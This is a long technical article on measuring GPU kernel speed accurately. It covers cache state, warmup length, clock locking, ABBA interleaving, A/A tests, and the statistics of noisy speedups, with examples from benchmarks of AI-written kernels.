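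The speedup from data left in the cache by earlier runs mostly disappears when the data is much larger than the cache, because each run displaces what the next one will need. NVBench, NVIDIA's benchmarking library, reports both a cold time and an average over back-to-back runs. In its sample output, a kernel working on 64 MB of data on a GPU with a 6 MB cache takes 262.4 microseconds cold and 262.0 back to back. Newer GPUs have larger caches, up to about 128 MB on a B200, so inputs that would have overflowed an older card's cache can now fit.

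Menlo noticed the problem when one matrix multiplication ran at more than 100% of the maximum speed the team had observed on its card. The largest matrix in that multiplication has 19,456 × 2,560 entries, or about 100 MB at two bytes each. After the team began flushing the cache before each run, every kernel measured below 100%. *Timing a kernel*, a page in the documentation of ATLAS, a linear-algebra library for CPUs, describes a similar sign. Short vectors seemed to run faster than long ones, which the page calls "a patent impossibility" if the caches had been properly flushed.

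Such a check would miss many cache effects. Mao's copy kernel reads and writes a total of about 6.3 MB per run, so its warm time corresponds to about 660 GB per second. This is below the 936 GB per second that the card's main memory can deliver, so the warm result looks plausible.

### Ways to empty the cache

CUDA has no command for emptying the L2 cache, so harnesses usually displace its contents by writing zeros to a buffer of the same size before each timed run. Menlo and Mao's published code reads the cache size from the GPU. Atkins and MacLeod's example fixes the buffer at 40 MB to match an A100, so running it unchanged on a B200, which has a larger cache, could leave most of the old data in place.

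Overwriting the cache can also slow down the kernel under test. In *ThunderKittens 2.0*, a post about a library for writing GPU kernels, Sul and Ré report that flushing noticeably lengthened the measured time, even when the flush was outside the timed interval. The post doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that the zeros stay in the cache at first, as Atkins and MacLeod describe, and the GPU has to write them to main memory while the timed kernel brings in its own data.

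Flushing the cache can take longer than running the kernel. Triton's timing function clears a 256 MB buffer between runs. On the NVIDIA A40 that Hochgraf used, each clearing took 394 microseconds, while the matrix multiplications tested averaged 91. Without the clearing, they averaged 92.3 microseconds, so Hochgraf concluded that clearing had a minor effect on the results. But the average is weak evidence for small kernels, because the runs ranged from 3 microseconds to 4 milliseconds and the long ones dominate it.

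Another approach is to change the input data on every run. Atkins and MacLeod warn that this may not be enough for a neural network layer, because its weights stay the same and can remain in the cache. Rotating buffers extend the idea to all of the data, including the weights. The harness makes many copies of the inputs and uses the next copy on each run, so that by the time it returns to the first copy, the others have displaced it from the cache. No flush is needed between runs, so a single pair of CUDA events can time all of them, which is a big advantage over flushing for short kernels.

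Sul and Ré rotate through copies of the inputs whenever the inputs total less than three times the size of the cache. With 10 MB of inputs on a B200, their formula gives 39 copies. However, their published pseudocode lets very small inputs stay in the cache. With 0.1 MB of inputs, the 500 warmup runs touch only about 50 MB, which fits in the cache. The timed runs then start again from the first copy, which is still cached. Continuing the rotation from where the warmup stopped would fix this.

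CUDA graphs can cause the same problem, because a replay always uses the same addresses. FlashInfer's graph timer clones the inputs to keep the cache cold, but a graph with the default ten calls can use at most ten copies. If each copy is 1 MB, all ten fit in a large cache and could still be there for later replays, unless the user raises the number of calls. The timer also clones only the tensors (arrays of numbers) that it receives as arguments. If a candidate stores its weights inside an object, they stay warm, which puts a baseline that receives them as arguments at a disadvantage.

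These methods may not clear the GPU's instruction cache, which holds the kernel's code. AMD's benchmarking code rotates the two input matrices and clears the instruction cache in a separate step.

### When a warm cache is the right choice

Menlo prefers a cold cache because a large model runs many kernels, and each is likely to displace the previous kernel's data. That is often true of a model's weights, but less often of the data passed from one operation to the next. Suppose a language model is generating text for eight users, and each layer passes on 4,096 numbers per user at two bytes each. That is 64 KB, which the previous kernel has just written and which is probably still in the cache. The layer's weight matrix, at 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, takes up 34 MB. Between uses of this matrix, the model reads all of its other weights, which can run to several gigabytes, so the matrix is probably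 no longer in the cache when it is next needed.

In this example, the input is in the cache when the kernel starts, but the weights are not. Flushing the whole cache before timing removes the input, while repeating the kernel on the same data leaves the weights cached. A benchmark would match this example more closely if it flushed the cache, ran the preceding operation untimed, and then timed the kernel.

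Whether the data is already in the cache when timing starts can change which of two kernels is faster. In an invented example, two kernels perform the same operation on 4 MB of input, and both need some sines and cosines. The first calculates them in 2 microseconds, and the second reads them from a 4 MB table. Main memory delivers 1 MB per microsecond, the cache delivers 4 MB per microsecond, and reading and calculating do not overlap. If all the data comes from main memory, the first kernel wins, taking 6 microseconds to the second's 8. If it all comes from the cache, the second wins, taking 2 microseconds to the first's 3.

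| What is in the cache | Kernel that calculates | Kernel that reads the table |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 + 2 = 6 µs | 4 + 4 = 8 µs |
| The input | 1 + 2 = 3 µs | 1 + 4 = 5 µs |
| The table | 4 + 2 = 6 µs | 4 + 1 = 5 µs |
| Both | 1 + 2 = 3 µs | 1 + 1 = 2 µs |

With a cold cache, the calculating kernel is 1.33 times as fast as the table kernel. With a warm cache, the table kernel is 1.5 times as fast as the calculating kernel. Whether the input is cached affects both kernels' times equally, so the ranking depends only on whether the table is in the cache. In a real model, that depends on how much other data the GPU reads between two uses of the table.

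A search that always times candidates with a warm cache would therefore be systematically biased towards kernels that read more memory to calculate less.

The problem is older than AI-written kernels. Whaley and Castaldo (2008), in *Achieving accurate and context-sensitive timing for code optimization*, blame poor timers for software that looks good in papers but delivers only a fraction of the reported speed in real use. ATLAS's *Better kernel timing does not always yield faster GEMM* gives a CPU example. The library's kernel timer leaves out a later step that divides the work to suit the L2 cache, so a kernel that is slower in the timer can make the complete matrix multiplication faster.

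The state of the cache matters less for kernels that spend most of their time calculating, and FlashInfer's documentation suggests timing them with a warm cache. For a small kernel that spends most of its time reading memory, reporting both warm-cache and cold-cache times, as NVBench does, at least shows how much the state of the cache affects the result.

### Published settings

Harnesses differ widely in how long they warm up. The table converts each setting into the time it would take for a 10-microsecond kernel.

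| Harness | Warmup | Timed runs | Warmup for a 10 µs kernel | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 runs | 10 | 0.03 ms | Warm |
| Re-timing in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* | 5 runs | 100, first discarded | 0.05 ms | Cold |
| AMD's AgentKernelArena | 10 runs | 100 | 0.1 ms | No flush described |
| Menlo | 10 runs | 20 | 0.1 ms | Cold, by overwriting |
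| Sul and Ré | 500 runs | 100 | 5 ms | Cold, by rotation |
| Triton's timing function | 25 ms | 100 ms of runs | 25 ms | Cold, by overwriting |
| FlashInfer's graph timer | 25 ms | 100 ms of runs | 25 ms | Cold, by rotation |
| Arellano, after the fix | 5,000 runs | 100 | 50 ms | Cold, by rotation |

The shortest and longest warmups differ by a factor of more than 1,600. Three runs can be enough to load a library, but Zhang and colleagues also intend them to stabilise the GPU's frequency, and 0.03 milliseconds is probably too short for that. Sul and Ré chose 500 runs to let the GPU's power draw settle, and they pause for half a second between kernels to let the chip cool. In their experience, such choices, including how to clear the cache, can together change a result by up to 10%. Some users of existing benchmarks have increased the number of runs themselves. *The FM Agent* (2025), which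 describes an AI system whose tasks include writing kernels, raised the warmup for its KernelBench tests from 1 run to 32 and the timed runs from 10 to 128.

When the user sets a measurement time in milliseconds, the number of runs adapts to the length of the kernel, but the harness has to estimate how many runs will fill that time. Hochgraf found that Triton based this estimate on runs before warmup, so it often timed fast kernels for much less than the requested 100 milliseconds. As an invented example, if a kernel takes 200 microseconds before warmup and 20 after, the harness schedules 500 runs and finishes in 10 milliseconds. The fastest candidates may therefore get the smallest share of the requested time, which makes their timings noisier.

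### Checking that the warmup was long enough

The simplest test of how much warmup a kernel needs is to start a fresh process, skip the warmup, record the time of every run and plot time against run number. The times usually start high, fall and then level off, and the warmup should end well after they level off. For a kernel that takes a few microseconds, single readings are too coarse to show small changes, so it helps to plot the first 20 or so runs individually and the rest as averages over blocks of 100.

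If the harness reports only an average, repeating the measurement with different warmup lengths gives similar information. Without pinning, Arellano's kernel averaged 36.07 microseconds with no warmup, 18.49 after 100 warmup runs and 18.48 after 500. The last two differ by less than 0.1%, so 100 warmup runs were enough for that kernel on that machine.

The test has to follow the harness's real sequence, including any compilation between the baseline and the candidate. It should cover both kernels, because a plot of the baseline alone would have missed the move to another core. A sudden step late in the plot may mean the process has moved again, while a slow drift is more likely to come from the GPU's clock or temperature.

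The plot can level off even when the cache is in the wrong state. On a small input, every run after the first may read from the cache, and the plot then levels off at the warm time. Timing the kernel again with rotating buffers shows how far the warm time is from the cold time.

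## Keeping clock-speed changes out of the comparison

A kernel's measured time can keep changing after warmup because the GPU's clock speed depends on load, power and temperature. At a core clock speed of 1.6 GHz, the GPU's processors go through 1.6 billion cycles per second and can do a limited amount of work in each one. If the clock speed changes between the timing of the baseline and the timing of the candidate, the harness records a difference in speed that the code didn't cause.

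### How a GPU sets its clock speed

An idle GPU runs at low clock speeds. Boost raises them under load, and the extra heat can later cause throttling. The blog post *Limit clock speed and memory speed on an Nvidia GPU* notes that the core clock can change several times per second, especially on a laptop, while the memory clock changes less often.

A GPU can lower its clock for reasons other than heat. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, lets a program read why the GPU is running at its current speed, and the *NVML API Reference Guide* (NVIDIA, 2026) lists idling, a cap on power draw and a temperature limit among the possible reasons. The guide's 2024 edition also describes sync boost, a setting that makes all the GPUs in a group run at the lowest clock any of them has to use, so one hot GPU can slow down a candidate kernel on another. The largest drop comes from a hardware slowdown, which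 cuts the core clock at least in half, according to ManagedCuda's *Enum nvmlClocksThrottleReason*.

The clock speed can even depend on the input values. Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026), in *ZYFA*, ran one loop of matrix instructions on an AMD MI355X and changed only those values. The clock ran at 2.34 GHz when the values stayed constant, 2.07 GHz when they changed with every instruction, and 1.91 to 1.97 GHz when they were random bits. Every bit that flips draws current, and the monitoring data suggest that a fast-acting current limit lowered the clock. The board stayed below its power cap of 1,400 watts.

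These adjustments take much longer than a small kernel takes to run. Anthony and colleagues found that the clock needs a few seconds of uninterrupted work to settle, while 100 runs of a 5-microsecond kernel last half a millisecond. The clock during such a short test therefore depends heavily on what the GPU was doing beforehand. If the GPU sat idle during compilation, the candidate may start at a low clock, or it may run at a higher clock than the baseline did because the chip has cooled.

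### How a clock change becomes a false speedup

In a hypothetical example, a kernel needs 16,000 cycles of calculation and never waits for memory. The harness times it as the baseline while the GPU runs at 1.6 GHz, and it takes 10 microseconds. The harness then times an identical candidate at 1.9 GHz, which takes 8.42 microseconds. The clock change alone produces a measured speedup of 10/8.42, or 1.19.

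More repeats would not correct this. If single timings vary randomly by about 2%, timing each kernel 10,000 times instead of once cuts the random error in the speedup from about 0.03 to 0.0003, but the measured speedup stays close to 1.19.

The error is smaller for a kernel that has to wait for data. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), NVIDIA's benchmark for AI-written kernels, estimates the shortest possible running time of a kernel as

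time = max(operations / calculation rate, bytes / memory bandwidth).

The calculation rate is proportional to the core clock, while memory bandwidth depends mainly on the memory clock, which the GPU sets separately. A kernel is compute-bound if calculating takes longer than moving the data, and memory-bound if moving the data takes longer. Real kernels often fall in between. If the example kernel spent half of its 10 microseconds waiting for memory and the other half calculating, the move to 1.9 GHz would give a false speedup of 1.09.

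A clock change can also alter which of two kernels is faster, because kernels respond differently to the core clock. Suppose a compute-bound kernel takes 10 microseconds at 1.6 GHz and 8.42 at 1.9 GHz, while a memory-bound kernel takes 9 at either speed. The memory-bound kernel is faster at 1.6 GHz but slower at 1.9 GHz.

An experiment in *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (Nishizawa, Kawai and Ren, 2026) suggests that such reversals can happen with real code. The researchers compared two ways of running part of an atmospheric simulation. The version built around library matrix multiplications took 5.0% less time than a single fused kernel on an NVIDIA GB200, but 6.9% more on an A100. When they limited the number of active processors on the A100, the ranking there reversed to match the GB200. With fewer active processors, more memory bandwidth is available for each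 processor cycle. Lowering the core clock also increases bandwidth per cycle, although this experiment did not vary the clock.

Clock changes of this size occur in ordinary benchmarking. Chu and Li (2026), in *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch*, say that boost clock typically varies by 5 to 15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. For a compute-bound kernel, that alone could produce a measured speedup of 1.05 to 1.15. *What Irregularity Costs* reports a rise from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within one session, which was larger than several of the differences between programming languages that the paper was meant to measure.

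The error may also favour the optimised program. Chu and Li point out that an optimised program often does less work and draws less power, so it may run at a higher clock speed than the baseline. If the baseline also runs long enough to overheat, throttling slows it further. Both effects would inflate the measured speedup, and averaging over more runs would not remove them.

### Locking the clock

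The most direct remedy is to lock the clock speeds before timing anything. On NVIDIA GPUs, `nvidia-smi --lock-gpu-clocks=1500` sets the core clock to 1,500 MHz, and `--lock-memory-clocks` does the same for the memory. The tool also lists the speeds a card supports and has commands to undo these settings. NVIDIA advises against relying on `SetStablePowerState`, a function in Microsoft's DirectX 12 graphics interface, because it does not lock the memory clock.

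The commands need administrator rights, which users of shared or rented machines often lack. In the forum thread *Using NVML API on HPC cluster without root access*, a user of a shared A100 system tried a script that an administrator would run once to give ordinary users control, but it failed with the error "Not Supported" even with administrator rights.

A GPU can still run below its locked clock speed. The blog post *Limit clock speed and memory speed on an Nvidia GPU* calls the setting a limit rather than a true lock, because the GPU still throttles if it gets too hot. The power cap can also push the clocks below the requested speed, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2023). A harness that locks a card at its highest boost clock may therefore time the first few candidates at that speed and the rest at a lower one. The blog post recommends watching the clocks during an experiment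 and choosing a speed that the GPU can sustain throughout.

Chu and Li automate this choice with a method called probe-and-lock. Their tool runs a large matrix multiplication on the GPU, with one second of warmup and about 1.5 seconds of measurement, and locks the clock at the median speed it observed. It saves that speed for six hours, so the baseline and the optimised version run at the same setting. Two and a half seconds may not be enough to heat the chip fully, and a kernel that draws more power than the test load could still force the clock down, so Chu and Li go too far in describing the resulting speedup as immune to clock changes by construction. Their method is still much safer than locking at the highest boost speed.

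*SOL-ExecBench* locks the core clock at a fixed speed for each type of GPU. On NVIDIA's B200, that speed is 1,500 MHz, compared with the roughly 1,965 MHz the GPU can reach unlocked. The lower clock makes kernels that draw a lot of power less likely to force the GPU to slow down during a test. But it also slows calculation while memory runs at its usual speed, so a candidate that does less calculation gains more in the benchmark than it would at a higher clock.

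A harness should also check that the lock worked. *StarSD* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, shows how to do this. The researchers read the core clock through NVML before each run of their small draft model. The clock stayed at 2,400 MHz with the lock on, but was higher and varied without it. They discarded some very low readings, which they attributed to the start and end of a task. Anyone who copies that step should check the cause first, because idling and throttling also produce low readings.

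A clock lock can appear in the settings without taking effect. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) reports that a memory-clock lock on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and other devices, worked only if the researchers also stopped a separate bandwidth manager. They advise checking the recorded clock speeds rather than trusting the settings file alone. A harness can't sample the clock during a 5-microsecond kernel run, but it can record the clock speed and any throttling reasons before and after each batch, and repeat the batch if either changed.

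### Interleaving the baseline and the candidate

Interleaving needs no special rights. The harness alternates between baseline and candidate runs instead of timing all of one and then all of the other, so slow changes in clock speed affect both. In *What Irregularity Costs*, the harness runs all three versions of the program in each repetition and rotates which one runs first. To check that the rotation worked, it compares the first half of each version's timings with the second half. It also records clock speeds and temperatures for every test case.

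The order of the turns matters. In an invented example, the baseline (A) and an identical candidate (B) both take 10 microseconds at the start, but the GPU slows down steadily, so the measured time rises by 0.1 microseconds with each batch. The times for the four batches are therefore 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 microseconds, whichever kernel is running.

| Order | Mean for A | Mean for B | Measured speedup of B |
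|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 10.05 µs | 10.25 µs | 0.980 |
| ABAB | 10.10 µs | 10.20 µs | 0.990 |
| ABBA | 10.15 µs | 10.15 µs | 1.000 |

Simple alternation only halves the error, because B runs second in every pair. In ABBA order, A gets positions 1 and 4, and B gets positions 2 and 3. Each kernel's positions add up to 5, so a steady drift adds the same amount to both totals.

*WARPLINE* (Yin, Grover and Zhou, 2026) uses ABBA order in a system that helps AI agents optimise kernels. Its harness times the agent's current kernel as A and the proposed replacement as B. Each round begins with a warmup and takes medians over repeated calls, with the cache flushed before every call. The harness then compares the geometric means of those medians, and accepts the replacement only if the gain exceeds a margin based on the variation in the current kernel's timings. Geometric means suit clock drift because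 a slower clock multiplies running times instead of adding a fixed amount. If drift makes each batch take 1% longer than the one before, the four batches take 1, 1.01, 1.01² and 1.01³ times as long as they would without drift. These factors multiply to 1.01³ for both A and B, so the drift cancels exactly.

ABBA does not cancel a drift that speeds up or levels off. If the four batches measure 10.0, 10.4, 10.5 and 10.5 microseconds, as they might while a hot chip settles at a lower clock, the means are 10.25 for A and 10.45 for B, so B looks 2% slower even if the two kernels are identical. A longer warmup would help, and so would following each ABBA with BAAB, which swaps the two kernels. A then runs in positions 1, 4, 6 and 7, and B in 2, 3, 5 and 8. Both sets of positions add up to 18, and their squares add up to 102, so the order cancels quadratic drift as well as linear drift. A sudden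 jump in the clock partway through can still affect one kernel more than the other, which is a reason to repeat the whole sequence several times.

Interleaving also takes more GPU time, because the harness has to rerun the baseline for every candidate instead of reusing a saved time. For kernels that run for microseconds, the extra time is usually small compared with the seconds that compilation takes.

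Even perfect interleaving does not control the clock speed at which kernels are compared. In the earlier example of a compute-bound and a memory-bound kernel, one is faster at 1.6 GHz and the other at 1.9 GHz. A search that interleaves without locking the clock could therefore select one kind of kernel in the morning and the other in the afternoon if the clock speed changes in between. Where permissions allow locking, using both remedies is better than using either alone.

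### The case for leaving the clock unlocked

Most GPUs in real use run with unlocked clocks, so a benchmark with a locked clock measures a condition that few users will meet. *Limit clock speed and memory speed on an Nvidia GPU* acknowledges this limitation of its own instructions and adds that letting the clock vary can give more realistic results.

Anthony and colleagues compared an attention kernel from AMD's library with an early version of their own. For the same work, AMD's kernel took 2,051 cycles and the early version took 2,470, so at equal clock speeds AMD's would be 1.20 times as fast. But the GPU ran at 1.95 GHz with AMD's kernel and 2.35 GHz with the early version. Dividing cycles by clock speed gives 1.05 microseconds for both. Locking the clock at one speed for both kernels would have shown a 20% advantage for AMD's that did not exist when the GPU adjusted its own clock.

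A kernel that keeps the arithmetic units busier can draw more current and force the clock down. Chu and Li describe the opposite effect, in which their optimised programs may run at a higher clock because they do less work. No standard correction will fit both cases.

Input data also affects the comparison. Many benchmarks use random numbers, and Anthony and colleagues warn that speed on random inputs does not reliably predict speed on the data inside a real model. On data from three real models, their final kernels were 1.16 to 1.76 times as fast as AMD's. On random inputs, the 8-bit versions were 1.26 to 1.99 times as fast. The difference between these ranges can't be attributed to the clock alone, because the random inputs were also twice as long. On the real data, though, their kernel needed fewer cycles than AMD's and ran at a lower clock.

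With unlocked clocks, a well-cooled GPU in a half-empty rack and a hot one in a full rack will run the same kernel at different speeds. Candidates in a search may differ by 2 or 3%, so a clock speed that varies by 5 to 15% would hide most of the differences. It seems best to lock the clock near its sustained speed while searching, and to unlock it when estimating how much a finished kernel will help in deployment.

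An unlocked test also has to last long enough for each kernel to settle at its own clock speed. Anthony and colleagues measured sustained speeds over about 2.5 seconds of uninterrupted launches, which is half a million runs of a 5-microsecond kernel. If the harness switches between two kernels every millisecond, both will probably run at an intermediate clock speed, and the test will miss the difference in clock speed it was meant to include. Blocks of several seconds in ABBA order would preserve that difference and still cancel a slow drift in temperature. When a kernel is only a small part of a larger program, the rest of the program largely determines the clock speed, so timing the whole program is more informative than running the kernel alone for seconds.

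### Locked and unlocked results for the same kernels

In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write kernels for all 235 problems in *SOL-ExecBench*, and published speedups from two sets of machines. The final kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 5.30 on the researchers' own B200 GPUs and 4.47 on the benchmark's official site. The official site locks the core clock at 1,500 MHz, while the researchers' GPUs ran unlocked at up to about 1,965 MHz.

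Both figures use the same published baseline times. NVIDIA has not released the baseline code, so the researchers could not time it on their own GPUs. They therefore computed their local speedup by dividing the benchmark's baseline time, presumably measured at the locked clock speed, by a candidate time measured at a higher clock speed. This is the same mismatch as in the 1.6 and 1.9 GHz example.

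Qu and colleagues define the "host factor" as the site's time for a kernel divided by their own time for it. The two means imply an average host factor of 5.30/4.47, or about 1.19, which the researchers attribute to the clock. But the clock was not the only difference. The official figure includes 26 problems for which the researchers used their own timings, because they did not publish the site's results. Those problems contribute the same local speedups to both means, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Without them, the average host factor for the other 209 problems is about 1.21.

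The site's GPUs were also in different machines, possibly with different cooling, processors or drivers. The timing procedure was probably not a large factor, since the researchers used the benchmark's own harness, with the same 10 warmup runs, 50 timed runs and cache flushing.

The size of the gap fits the clock explanation. If every kernel were compute-bound and the unlocked GPUs always ran at 1,965 MHz, the host factor would be 1,965/1,500, or 1.31. The average would be lower if some kernels were limited by memory speed, or if the GPUs could not hold their top speed under load. The host factor also varies between kernels. One kernel for a compressed neural-network layer had a speedup of 13.69 locally and 11.03 on the site, a host factor of 1.24. The clock is probably the main cause, but only timing the same kernels on the same GPU at both clock settings would show how much of the gap comes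 from other differences between the machines.

A gap of this size matters most for small gains. With a host factor of 1.21, an exact copy of the baseline would have a local speedup of 1.21, and a candidate with a local speedup of 1.10 would be about 9% slower than the baseline on the official site. The researchers corrected for this when they chose which kernels to submit, but the agents optimised the uncorrected local timings. A constant factor would leave the agents' rankings unchanged, but the factor varies from kernel to kernel, so the agents may sometimes have preferred a candidate that gained more from the higher clock over one that would have been faster on the site.

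## Finding out how noisy the measurements are

Warming up, controlling the cache and locking the clock all reduce timing errors, but the remaining error depends on the machine and the kernel. To measure it with an A/A test, the tester submits two copies of the same code as if they were two candidates. The true speedup of one copy over the other is 1, so any other result is a measurement error.

### Running an A/A test

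Both copies should go through the same full pipeline as real candidates, including compilation and any wait for a free GPU. A quick timing script on an idle machine would miss errors like the one Arellano found, in which compiling the candidate moved the process to another CPU core. The harness must also treat the copies as different programs. If it reuses the first copy's compiled code or saved result for the second, the test skips the steps that could cause an error.

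For each pair, the tester records the log speedup, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first copy's time to the second's. A speedup and its reverse then have the same size with opposite signs, so 1.25 becomes +0.223 and 0.8 becomes −0.223. Small log speedups are close to fractional gains, so 0.02 is a gain of about 2%.

The tester then repeats the whole procedure in new processes, on different days and on every machine that the search will use. Including both short and long kernels helps, because their noise differs. The copies should run in the harness's usual order, since swapping them at random would hide an error that always favours the copy that runs second.

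The centre of the resulting distribution shows systematic error, and its spread shows random noise. Suppose that 200 independent pairs have a mean log speedup of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.07 (invented numbers). Chance would typically move the mean by only 0.07/√200, or 0.005, so the harness almost certainly makes the second copy look about 3% faster. Each speedup includes the noise of two timings, so if their errors are independent, each timing has a noise of 0.07/√2, or about 5%.

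PIE, a 2024 project that taught language models to speed up programs, reported false speedups of 1.91 on identical code, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites this as evidence that raw timings on small tests are very noisy. A single number like this could be a typical error or a rare extreme, so a tester should keep the whole distribution of errors.

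A recent A/A test found much smaller errors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, asked AI agents to speed up 32 scientific programs on CPUs. As a control, they also submitted all 32 programs unchanged, and the harness evaluated each one once. The measured speedups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. Twenty-seven were within 2% of 1, but three of the unchanged programs appeared to be 6 to 8% slower than the originals.

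The three largest errors were all on the slow side. If errors in either direction were equally likely, that would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence of a systematic error. The benchmark's score is the average share of running time saved, with slowdowns counted as zero, so noise alone gave the unchanged programs a score of 0.40%.

### Runs, processes, machines and agents

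Repeated runs in one process vary in speed, but they share many conditions. When a process starts, it gets particular memory addresses and a CPU core, and PyTorch may choose a particular algorithm for it. Much of this can stay the same until the process ends. A second process may get different conditions and be slightly faster or slower throughout. Machines also differ, for example in cooling and drivers.

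If a tester times a kernel in P processes on one machine, with R runs in each, the variance of the average time is

process variance / P + run variance / (P × R).

In a hypothetical example, the noise is 5% between runs in the same process and 2% between processes. Averaging 1,000 runs in one process reduces the run noise to 0.16%, but the process noise is still 2%, so the total error is about 2.0%. A million runs in that process would give the same 2.0%. Splitting the 1,000 runs evenly across ten processes reduces the total error to about 0.65%.

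The 1,000 runs in a single process are therefore worth little more than one observation of that process's state, though they could be worth nearly 1,000 if processes hardly differed. The tester can check this by comparing the averages of several processes. With 5% run noise and 1,000 runs per process, the averages should differ by only a fraction of a percent if the state of the process has no effect, so differences of 2% would show that it does.

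Likewise, measuring the speedup in ten processes on one GPU doesn't show how much it would change on another GPU, however precise the average is.

Comparing AI agents adds another level of variation, because an agent usually writes different code each time it attempts the same task. Timing one of its kernels more carefully gives a better estimate of that kernel's speed, but doesn't show how well the agent would do on another attempt.

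### Mean, median and minimum

A harness has to reduce many timings to one number, and the usual choices estimate different things.

| Statistic | What it estimates | Effect of a few very slow runs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average time per run, and so the total for many runs | Large | One delay in the machine can change the result |
| Median | Time of a typical run | Small | It ignores slow runs that the kernel itself causes |
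| Minimum | Time under the best conditions seen | None | One unusually fast reading decides the result |

Whether slow runs should count depends on their cause. If another program on the machine delayed the kernel, the median is the better choice. But suppose a candidate takes 4.8 microseconds in 90% of runs and 10 microseconds in the rest because of how it accesses memory, while the baseline always takes 5 microseconds. The speedup is 1.04 using the median but 0.94 using the mean, which is what a user who runs the kernel millions of times will get.

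If the noise follows a bell curve with no outliers, a median also needs about 57% more runs than a mean to reach the same precision.

The minimum works well if disturbances can only add time, because the fastest run is then the least disturbed one. *KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score kernels that AI agents write for Arm CPUs. Each evaluation starts a new process, which on Linux stays on one CPU core. After 10 warmup samples, the harness takes 50 timed samples and keeps the fastest. Each sample repeats the kernel for at least 10 milliseconds, so for a short kernel the minimum is the fastest of 50 averages, and one unusually fast run can't determine the score.

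The minimum is misleading when conditions can also make a run unusually fast. A GPU may briefly boost its clock, or a coarse timer may round a reading down. The minimum also tends to fall as the number of runs grows. With 5% bell-curve noise, the fastest of 10 runs is on average 7.7% below the true mean, and the fastest of 100 is 12.5% below. If a harness ran the baseline 10 times and an identical candidate 100 times, the candidate would appear about 1.055 times as fast. Huang and colleagues prevent this by using the same settings for the baseline and the candidate.

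*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that optimise code, calculates speedup by dividing the baseline's median running time by the candidate's. Because running times rarely follow a bell curve, it then applies a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the timings together and checks whether one version's tend to be lower. If the test does not confirm a difference at the 10% threshold, the benchmark records a speedup of 1.

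This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't remove all false speedups. Most of the benchmark's final results use five timings per side. With five independent timings per side, the test would still rate identical code as faster on about 7.5% of inputs. The test also assumes that the timings are independent. If the five baseline timings came from one process and the five candidate timings from another, a difference between the processes could be mistaken for a difference in the code.

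### Why the average of noisy ratios is too high

Dividing one noisy time by another biases the speedup even if the timings are unbiased. Suppose the baseline and an identical candidate each take either 8 or 12 microseconds, with equal probability. The four equally likely speedups are 8/8, 12/12, 8/12 and 12/8, or 1, 1, 0.67 and 1.5. Their average is 1.04, although the true speedup is 1.

If the errors in the two log times are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation σ, the average ratio of the measured times is too high by a factor of exp(σ²).

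| Noise in each timing | Upward bias in the average speedup |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 4.1% |

Averaging more ratios does not reduce this bias, because the average converges to the wrong value. At 5% noise, the bias is too small to matter much and far smaller than the bias from picking the fastest of many candidates. At 20% noise, it could account for all of a claimed improvement.

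The remedy is to average the log speedups and convert the result back, which gives the geometric mean. In the example, the logs are 0, 0, −0.405 and +0.405, so they average to 0 and the speedup is 1. Dividing the baseline's average time by the candidate's also removes most of the bias if each average covers many runs. *CUDA-L1* averages ratios within groups, so this bias could make its speedups slightly too high, though noise that affects both programs in a round equally would cancel.

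### A confidence interval for the speedup

A measured speedup of 1.03 could be a real gain or noise, and a confidence interval helps to tell which. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-evaluation that timed the programs in four code benchmarks over 30 runs. Only 6.11% of the programs the benchmarks had labelled performant were significantly faster than their reference versions.

The simplest interval treats each session as one observation, where a session is a new process that times both the baseline and the candidate. If n independent sessions give log speedups with mean d and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is

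d ± t × s/√n,

where t is a standard value that depends on n, about 2.26 for 10 sessions and close to 1.96 for large numbers. Suppose that 10 sessions have a mean log speedup of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The interval is 0.03 ± 0.036, or −0.006 to 0.066. Converted back, the speedup is between 0.994 and 1.068, so the data are compatible with no gain at all.

A bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a bell curve. From P sessions, the tester draws P at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps all the runs from each drawn session. The tester computes the log speedup from this new set, repeats the draw 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

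The procedure must draw whole processes rather than individual runs. In the earlier example of ten processes with 100 runs each, the true error of the average time was 0.65%. Drawing the 1,000 runs individually would estimate it at about 0.17%, so the interval would be almost four times too narrow.

A bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of processes. With only five, its intervals tend to be too narrow, and with one process every draw is the same, so the interval has no width.

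An interval also covers only the kind of variation the tester sampled. Liu and colleagues point out that they computed their intervals for comparing agents by resampling the 32 tasks, so the intervals leave out variation from judging a program again or running an agent again. Similarly, an interval based on processes from one machine does not cover variation between machines.

### How many sessions a small difference needs

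The number of sessions depends on the noise σ in each session's log time and the difference δ that the tester wants to detect:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference between identical kernels, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. The factor of 2 accounts for noise in both times. With 5% noise and a 2% difference, n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.0025/0.0004 = 98, so the tester needs 98 independent sessions for each of the baseline and the candidate.

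| Noise per session | To detect 1% | To detect 2% | To detect 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63 | 16 | 3 |
| 5% | 392 | 98 | 16 |
| 10% | 1,568 | 392 | 63 |

The smallest entry is somewhat too low, because the formula assumes that the tester already knows the noise exactly.

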